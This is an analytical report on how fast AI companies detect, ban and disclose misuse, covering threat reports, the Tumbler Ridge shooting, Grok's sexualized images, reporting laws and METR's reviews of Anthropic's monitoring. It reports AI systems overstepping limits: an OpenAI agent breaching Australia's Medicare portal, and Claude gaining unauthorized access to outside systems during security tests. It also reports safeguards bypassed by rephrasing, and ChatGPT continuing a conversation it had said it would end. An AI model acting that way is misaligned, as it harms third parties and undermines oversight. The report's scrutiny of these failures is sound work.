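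Anthropic also published its distillation cases sooner, describing the first ones in a separate announcement in February. It did not describe the influence operations it had disrupted since December until the September report. In the February post, Anthropic argued that distillation undermines American limits on chip exports to China, a policy it supports, so it had both a political and a commercial reason to publish promptly.

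OpenAI took at least five months to report an operation that targeted the company itself. From late 2025, it noticed X accounts falsely claiming that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. It reported this in June 2026, after linking the accounts to a Chinese network that was using ChatGPT to write posts about tariffs. OpenAI could not remove the accounts because they were on X and none of them seemed to have posted text from its models. X suspended them on its own.

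Distillation is also easier to detect than an influence operation, because a competitor has to ask very many similar questions. Anthropic should therefore find it sooner, whatever its motives. The published cases don't give dates for first signals and bans, so they can't show whether Anthropic also decides faster when its own business is at stake.

### The cost of banning the wrong people

Faster bans carry a risk of mistakes. Between July and December 2025, users appealed about 52,000 of Anthropic's bans, and the company overturned about 1,700, or 3.3%. In the first half of 2026 it overturned 42,000, almost 25 times as many. The increase may be because Anthropic made more mistakes, banned many more accounts or judged appeals more generously.

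The 3.3% does not measure the share of bans that were wrong. Some wrongly banned people never appeal, and reviewers may reject a justified appeal. If only one in ten wrongly banned users had appealed and reviewers had recognized every mistake, the 1,700 reversals would imply 17,000 wrongful bans. Fraudsters can also appeal, which lowers the percentage.

A hacker who uses a stolen key appears in the company's records as the customer who owns it. Banning the account right away stops the hacker but may also shut down the customer's product, while first working out who sent which requests gives the hacker more time.

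Misuse is also hard to identify quickly in scientific research. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study toxins that could lead to new medicines or to weapons. It does not claim that either meant harm, and it says that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intentions in such technical work. Evidence of bad intent often emerges only over many conversations, so avoiding mistakes requires some delay.

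In both toxin cases Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. This is quicker because the company has to establish only where the user is, not what they intend. OpenAI could use the same approach, since it also blocks access from China and Russia. Social platforms rarely have such a simple rule to enforce. But location bans also affect the many people in China and Russia who evade the restrictions for ordinary reasons.

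Banning whole groups can also stop harmless work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were developing software for armed drones, but eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance jobs. Anthropic says that in its weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the people involved. That is reasonable if the same people controlled all nine, but a company that accepts looser links is more likely to ban someone who only shares a workplace or an internet connection with the culprit.

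### What the reports leave out

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. They are a tiny fraction of its enforcement, which included millions of bans in the first half of 2026. Complicated cases probably take longer to investigate than ordinary ones, which would make the company look slower than it usually is. But a company can also leave out cases it handled badly.

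Anthropic has studied one larger group, 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, again including only those for which it had enough detail. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Anthropic analyzed the users' techniques but did not report how long they had been active before it banned them. Since it must know when each account was opened and when it was banned, it could publish the median time between the two without revealing anything about how it catches people.

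The companies also judge their own performance, and Anthropic admits some failures. In one group of Chinese surveillance cases, Claude refused a request but complied when the user rephrased it, and in another it helped "across many sessions without intervention". These admissions are useful, but Anthropic does not say how many days those sessions covered or what eventually drew its attention.

The reports omit operations that the companies never found. Systematically searching old records, as Twitter did with tweets from 2016, would partly fix this. Anthropic did so on a small scale when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it ran a similar search for influence operations and published how long each had been running, the results would include some that its normal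 systems had missed. The search would still depend on the company knowing which accounts to check.

Some of the most consequential delays don't appear in threat reports. For example, the public learned from the press that OpenAI had banned the account of the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the attack.

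## Delays at AI companies that came out through the press, police and governments

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence and had decided not to tell the police. The public learned this from the press. Ministers, police and the victims' lawyers have since made public more dates about this case than OpenAI's threat reports give for any case.

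### The Tumbler Ridge timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Van Rootselaar asks ChatGPT for stories about torture and killing |
| May 2025 | She discusses attacks on two real places |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flags the account, staff debate telling the police, and OpenAI bans it |
| After the ban | She uses a second account |
| February 10, 2026 | She kills eight people |
| February 11 | OpenAI meets British Columbia officials and does not mention the account |
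| February 12 | OpenAI asks the province for a police contact |
| February 20 | The press reports the ban |
| February 21 | Police confirm that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting |
| February 24 | Canadian ministers question OpenAI in Ottawa |
| February 26 | OpenAI describes looser rules for telling the police |

How quickly OpenAI detected the danger depends on which chats count as the start. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar wrote about scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025, and that an automated review system flagged the messages. Measured from those days, OpenAI detected the danger very quickly.

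The chat logs that a California court unsealed on December 8, 2026 suggest an earlier start. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, quoted them at length in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) summarizes them. In May 2025, Van Rootselaar discussed a hypothetical attack on West Edmonton Mall and asked about its security. ChatGPT refused and said it was ending the conversation, but when she pressed, it replied 67 more times in the same thread, sometimes about how police might respond to a shooting. Days later, she described a plan to attack Brookfield Place in Calgary with a rifle and a van full of explosives.

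No court has tested Stacey's claims. If his excerpts are accurate and May is the right month to count from, OpenAI took at most two months to notice. The violent stories from December 2024 are a poor starting point, because many people write violent fiction and never hurt anyone.

ChatGPT's refusals in May could have led a human reviewer to the account weeks earlier, but OpenAI has not said whether refusals trigger a review.

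Even so, OpenAI noticed Van Rootselaar before she attacked anyone, which it does not seem to have done in some other cases. According to Mother Jones (2026), the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun three minutes before the shooting began. OpenAI says it found his account after learning of the attack and then gave it to the police. In Finland, a boy used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare a school stabbing, according to court documents. OpenAI has not commented publicly on that case.

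### The decision not to tell the police

About a dozen employees debated what to do about the account. Some thought the chats pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, people familiar with the matter told the *Journal*. The leaders decided against it within the month. In Zhang's Honduran case at Facebook, by contrast, everyone agreed that the network was bad but nobody made it a priority. OpenAI's failure was the decision itself, so a faster process would not have helped.

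Plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a further allegation that the global affairs team overruled the investigators. Chris Lehane, a political strategist, leads that team, which handles OpenAI's public relations and its relationships with politicians. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had the same conflict of interest that Zhang saw at Facebook. The plaintiffs have an interest in describing events this way, and OpenAI attributes the decision to the wording of its threshold.

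OpenAI therefore acted against the account within weeks of the first signal, which is a short decision lag by the measures used for bot networks. But it told the police nothing for seven and a half to eight and a half months, a very long disclosure lag by the same measures.

A ban also does less in a case like this than against bots. Removing a fake account ends the harm it does on the platform, at least until the operator makes another. Someone planning a shooting is dangerous whether or not she has an account, and a ban mostly means the company stops seeing what she writes. A Canadian law enforcement source told *Mother Jones* that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its corporate risk by cutting ties and leaving her to use another chatbot.

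After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she opened a second account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had a system to catch banned users who came back, but that it found her second account only after her name became public, which was after the attack. If OpenAI had noticed her return earlier, it could have treated it as a reason to reconsider the June decision. CP24 (2026) reports the families' allegation that OpenAI gave users clear instructions for opening new accounts, which they say made the ban misleading.

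### Two days to the police and ten to the public

OpenAI met with British Columbia officials on February 11, in a meeting arranged before the shooting. The province says the company did not mention the shooter's account, and that OpenAI asked the next day for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force (1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*). The people at the meeting may not have known about the account yet, because OpenAI would have needed the shooter's name to search for her, which is how it found the second account.

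The two days before OpenAI called the police probably made little difference, since the shooter was dead. But OpenAI then chose to say nothing in public for eight days, until reporters asked, although it knew that it had debated and rejected a referral. It could argue that the police were still collecting evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) appeared on the evening of February 20, Canadian time, and OpenAI confirmed the main facts. The RCMP confirmed the next day that the company had contacted it "after the incident". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the reports "profoundly disturbing".

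In late April, more than two months after the shooting, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

### Why OpenAI did not make a referral

In June 2025, OpenAI staff could refer an account to police only if it showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it set the threshold that high because unannounced police visits can distress users and their families, and because reporting people based on private conversations invades their privacy. O'Leary added that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, nearly all of them responsibly.

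The numbers support some of this, since a tiny error rate across hundreds of millions of people would send the police to many homes for nothing, much as an inaccurate bot detector flags more humans than bots. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told *Mother Jones* that this sort of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that the police do not always react properly to good reports. He also thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage harm.

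It is also unclear whether a referral would have saved anyone. Police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health. They had also removed guns and later returned them, though she used different guns in the shooting. Officers had detained her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. Police had already had chances to act and might have missed another, but a report about gun violence would have meant more to officers who had been to her home than to reviewers in California, who saw only the chats.

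Professional threat assessors mainly argue that a company with a high threshold for reporting requires its own information to prove what usually takes several sources. Before many mass shootings, a relative, teacher or colleague saw a warning sign but didn't know what others had seen. A threat assessment team collects these signs and judges them together, which a high threshold prevents. One American specialist told *Mother Jones* that institutions considering a report often "talk themselves out of it" because they fear making a wrongful one.

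OpenAI has since accepted part of the criticism. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. It kept the words "imminent and credible" but now interprets them more broadly. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

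The unsealed chats make this explanation less convincing. According to Stacey's excerpts, Van Rootselaar had named two targets and described the weapons for one of them weeks before OpenAI banned her, leaving out only the timing. Either the reviewers did not see the May conversations or they saw them and did not believe her. If they did not see them, the problem was how much of an account's history reviewers read, which a looser threshold would not fix. O'Leary's phrase "based on what we could see at that time" fits either possibility.

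Families have also alleged that OpenAI held back because it would lose market share if it took proper safety measures. Reporting one teenager could not have had that effect, but a reputation for reporting users might, since people tell ChatGPT things they would not post in public. No internal document made public so far shows that anyone at OpenAI considered this risk in June 2025.

Some critics of OpenAI don't want it to refer many more users to the police. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should be more open about their rules and decisions. That would not have forced a referral, but it would have let outsiders criticize OpenAI's threshold for referrals before anyone died.

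### When the rules changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its rules with outside experts "several months ago", though the change is sometimes dated to the letter of February 26. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not answer.

If OpenAI loosened its referral criteria in the autumn of 2025, it already held an account that met the new criteria and could have sent the file to the RCMP before the shooting. Apparently nobody went back to check old cases. Altman later agreed to a retroactive review of previously flagged accounts. Twitter had a similar problem with the Internet Research Agency accounts it found in 2015.

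O'Leary also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, regular checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems, and transparency about its referrals. The direct contact point would have saved a day in February. Transparency about referrals would be the most useful for measuring delay, if OpenAI publishes how long they take as well as how many it makes.

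The Ottawa meeting two days earlier had disappointed Evan Solomon, the AI minister. The justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not change. The federal government has considered covering chatbots in its online safety laws, according to The Logic. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the part AI played, the supply of weapons, and mental health care in remote areas (JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)).

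### The lawsuits

The parents of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. Other families sued in federal court in Northern California in April, and 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, joined them in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province sued later in September, and by November the California court had 41 cases.

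OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belonged in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's view that they concern local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California.

In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases. It argued that it has no duty to warn the police of violence and that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games. Stacey relies on a California ruling that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, and says that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

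The free speech argument applies more to the claim that ChatGPT's replies helped the shooter than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. The second claim is about what employees did after reading the chats, so it depends more on whether the law imposes a duty to warn.

The cases have already added to the record. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations over OpenAI's objections (Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*). Outsiders could not have read them without a leak or a court. If the lawsuits continue, the plaintiffs can ask for the internal messages from June 2025, which should show the day the software flagged the account and who decided against the referral.

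### Sexualized images made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought X in March 2025. Users could ask Grok in a public post on X to alter someone's photograph, and Grok posted the result as a reply. The same company could therefore see the request, the image and who spread it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 404 Media reports that Grok undresses women in photographs on request |
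| Late December 2025 | X makes it easier to edit posted pictures with Grok, and sexualized images multiply |
| January 2, 2026 | Reuters reports on the images, some of which show minors, and India's government orders X to act |
| January 9 | X limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers |
| January 10 and 11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the British regulator, opens a formal investigation of X |
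| January 14 | X says it has stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act |

X imposed its first restriction about two weeks after the new editing feature launched, and one that covered all users about a week later. Counted from the May 2025 report, the delay was eight months. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X sued in 2023, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in the 11 days to January 8. That is roughly 270,000 a day, so even a few days' delay affected many people.

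Difficulty of detection cannot explain this delay, because the images appeared in public under Grok's own name and victims complained about them on X. The company could change what Grok would produce, so it did not need to identify each abuser as it does with bots. In the first days of January, it instead warned users that they would be held responsible for any illegal content they made. It needed no tip from another firm, but it acted only after press reports and demands from governments.

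Under the first restriction, only paying subscribers could ask Grok to alter photographs on X after January 9, but people who did not pay could still use Grok's separate app and website. The British government complained that X had turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. X said that limiting the tools to subscribers made it easier to hold abusers accountable. That is plausible, since a payment leaves a name and card number, but it helps only after someone has made the image.

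X may also have wanted to keep a feature that attracted subscribers. The five days between the two restrictions are consistent with that motive, but also with X still building a better filter. The regulators' timing is more suggestive, because Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain all acted in those five days and X then extended the restriction to paying users. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January still obtained sexualized images, including when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

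### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

A company can also be slow to disclose what its own software has done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Because no user had misused the agent, OpenAI had nobody to ban and no user's privacy to weigh against warning the government, which it could easily have contacted. How long OpenAI knew about the breach without reporting it depends on when its staff discovered it, which is also when legal reporting deadlines usually start.

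### The failures that stay hidden

These cases have fuller timelines than the cases AI companies choose to publish, because other people also kept records. British Columbia's government knew what OpenAI had left out of a meeting, the RCMP knew when the company had called, and Grok's images had timestamps. But these cases are all failures, and they became public because the harm was visible or a government was the victim.

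A referral that worked would rarely make the news. If OpenAI warned the police about someone in 2025 and officers took that person's guns away, neither would have much reason to announce it. Less serious failures also stay hidden. The June 2025 debate became public only because the user later killed people, and OpenAI may have decided many similar cases the same way. Companies also see little of what happens on business accounts, since their contracts promise to leave that data largely alone. One person in the industry told *Mother Jones* that this was often "a total blind spot".

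We therefore can't tell from Tumbler Ridge whether OpenAI's old threshold was unreasonable in general. Suppose reviewers debated 1,000 accounts in a year, referred none, and one user went on to kill. Referring all of them would have produced 999 needless reports and one useful warning. If reviewers had debated only ten accounts and one of those users had killed, the threshold would look indefensible. OpenAI knows which of these is closer to the truth. Without naming anyone, it could use its retroactive review of flagged accounts to publish how many cases it would now refer and how long each had waited.

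## Reporting deadlines and outside checks for AI companies

California, New York and the European Union now have rules that set reporting deadlines for the most advanced AI models, but none was in force when OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to tell the police about Van Rootselaar. The rules could speed up disclosure in a disaster, but they don't cover most of the misuse that AI companies describe in their threat reports.

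### The deadlines

| Rules | Deadline for reporting | When the clock starts | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | January 1, 2027 |
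| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | August 2025 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Companies send the 15-day reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the most urgent cases, they must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police. Companies may amend a report when they learn more (SB 53's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack).

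New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments aligned the act with SB 53 and let the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. Victims can't sue under the act, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

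The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. The code's drafters assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the *Safety & Security Chapter* as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 deals only with a separate article of the act, which covers high-risk AI systems.

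A short deadline can still allow a late report, depending on when the clock starts. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote the December agreement between Hochul and the legislature, under which New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident occurred. Suppose an alert reaches a company on March 1 and its staff confirm the incident on April 15. New York's deadline would be April 18. California's would be March 16 if the alert counts as discovery, and April 30 if only the confirmation does. An incident that the company never notices has no deadline in any of these places.

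The state deadlines may not last. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic gave Congress would override significant parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the bill would displace so much state law that it is not clearly better than passing nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to critics that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

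### Which misuse the laws cover

In California, the deadline depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. An analysis by the California Assembly puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, if it results in death or injury, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk.

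Three cases from earlier sections show that little of this applies to ordinary misuse. The table applies the rules to each case as if they had been in force and the harm had occurred in the place they cover.

| Case | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| French firm's fake news sites | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Hacking campaign on stolen keys | No | Probably not | Probably, within 5 days |
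| Violent user, before an attack | No | Probably not | No |
| Violent user, after a fatal attack | No, unless more than 50 people die | Probably not | Possibly, within 10 days |

Nobody seems to have died or lost large sums because of the French network's articles. The EU code sets a 15-day reporting deadline when a model leads to an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company could dispute whether fake news about Congo infringes any such law, and the company would initially make that judgment itself.

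The hacker who broke into European parties and news organizations used stolen API keys, which let him use the model but not copy its weights, so California's definition does not cover the theft. The EU code mentions cyberattacks, and its wording extends to incidents that a model caused indirectly. If the break-ins were serious enough, Anthropic would have had five days to report them after learning that the hacker was using Claude. The public did not learn of them until September, but the EU report would go to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public.

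The 24-hour rule in SB 53 would not have applied to Tumbler Ridge. Brookings describes the rule as covering an "imminent public threat", and a teenager who names her targets may well pose one, but the rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. A user talking about a shooting is not one, and the deaths of eight people afterwards would not meet the threshold either. The EU code could have required a report within ten days of OpenAI learning that ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths, but OpenAI contacted the police after two days anyway. None of the deadlines would have applied during the eight months before the attack, when OpenAI stayed silent.

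The definitions also leave out some failures by the companies' own software. SB 53 would apparently not have required a report when an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, because there was no reported death or injury. In the EU, a comparable breach could have triggered the five-day reporting deadline.

### What regulators will publish

California has published no incident figures so far. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on January 1, 2027, and showed none filed by August 2026. New York can have no figures until its law takes effect. Few or no incidents in California's first report will mean there were few disasters, but millions of ordinary bans could occur in a year without producing one reportable incident.

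The annual report will contain only anonymized totals. California's public records law does not cover the individual reports, so journalists cannot use it to request them. CalMatters (2025) reported that state lawmakers and the governor will receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed, but the statute only allows officials to pass them on and does not require it.

A California report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. It need not give the date of the first signal or of any action the company took, so even a complete report would not show how quickly the company detected the incident or acted on it. The EU code asks for more, including the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events and the company's response. If the AI Office also recorded when each company first received an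 alert, it could calculate detection lag and decision lag for every case and publish the medians without naming any company.

### Whether deadlines discourage companies from looking

A deadline that starts with discovery gives a company a reason not to look for problems. Zhang made the same objection to the self-assessments in the British bill. New York's deadline starts with a formal determination, so a company may also be tempted to put that off while its lawyers discuss the facts.

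Lawmakers have tried to reduce the risks of reporting for companies. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with European data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but suggests it may be too early to tell whether the principle will hold in practice. The confidentiality of California's reports serves the same purpose, but it also removes the public pressure that made platforms act faster in several of the cases above.

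A company cannot rely on being the only one who knows about an incident. California's emergency office, Cal OES, accepts reports from both developers and the public through a confidential portal. SB 53 also extends whistleblower protections, so an employee who sees a warning go unanswered has somewhere to report it. The EU code asks companies to check police reports, news and social media for incidents involving their models. These measures don't force a company to search its own logs, but they make it riskier not to. Whether they make enough of a difference will depend on regulators penalizing companies that overlooked obvious signs more heavily than companies that reported late.

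### What METR found, and what it was allowed to see

AI companies can also let outsiders inspect their monitoring before anything goes wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this most extensively with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

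METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

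That review concerned what Claude does by itself, mostly when Anthropic's own staff use it. It did not examine how Anthropic detects hackers or propagandists among its customers, so it isn't evidence of how fast the company bans them. It is still a reason for caution about companies' threat reports, because in this one case, where outsiders could compare a company's public account of its monitoring with a fuller version, the public account gave too good an impression.

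The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They gave Anthropic the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it also kept more secret, redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they do not know when reading a company's own threat report.

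Preparing for an outside check can reveal problems a company has missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of Claude's work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the model had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident from January, which staff found about seven months later, in August, while gathering more records for METR. Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly, and its first search had missed a set of records, much as Facebook's quick takedown before the 2018 midterms missed some accounts.

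Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. Software flagged 9.2 million records, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These records came from Anthropic's own tests and training, so a similar search of customers' conversations for old influence operations would raise objections that this one did not.

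### Chat logs and privacy

Letting outsiders read chat logs would put users' privacy at risk. Replacing names with codes helps less with chat logs than with public posts, because people identify themselves in what they tell a chatbot about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble. A leak from a research group could harm users who had done nothing wrong.

A company could release the dates and trigger of each ban without releasing the conversations, and that would give outsiders much of what they need to measure delay. The EU code lists privacy-preserving analysis of metadata as an example of good monitoring. In Europe, the Digital Services Act's researcher access rules may provide a legal route to such data.

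Someone has to read some conversations, not just check dates, to judge whether a ban was justified or whether reviewers should have understood an alert sooner. An auditor could read a small random sample on the company's premises without being allowed to take copies. This would protect users better than handing logs to universities, but the company would know which files the auditor had opened, and the public would have to trust the auditor's summary.

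### Planting misuse to time the response

Zhang's idea of planting violations on social platforms would avoid most of the privacy problem if applied to AI companies, because the testers would read only their own conversations. They could open accounts with an AI company, use them to write propaganda about an invented politician in an invented country without publishing any of it, and record how long each account lasted. After each ban, they could return under a new identity and record how long the new account lasted. Banned users returned in both the virus research case and Tumbler Ridge, so the second measurement may matter more than the first.

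The number of planted accounts would limit the test's precision. If a company banned 12 of 20 within a month, its true rate for such accounts could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A test of that size could distinguish a company that catches nearly everything from one that catches almost nothing, as the purchase tests on social platforms did, but it could not rank two similar companies.

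Testers would also need legal protection, since posing as a propagandist and returning after a ban both break the companies' terms. The EU code provides some. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or endangering the public. The companies also may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. But these protections were written for people who test what a model can do, using access the company has granted. It is unclear whether they would cover someone who tests the company's investigators without warning, and if the company were told which accounts to expect, it could simply ban them.

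A tester posing as a propagandist could not test the decision at issue in Tumbler Ridge, which was whether to refer an account to the police. That would require an account that appeared to belong to a real person planning violence. If the company correctly referred the account, officers might go to the tester's home, so the police would have to know about the test in advance. The test would also have to be kept secret from the company's reviewers.
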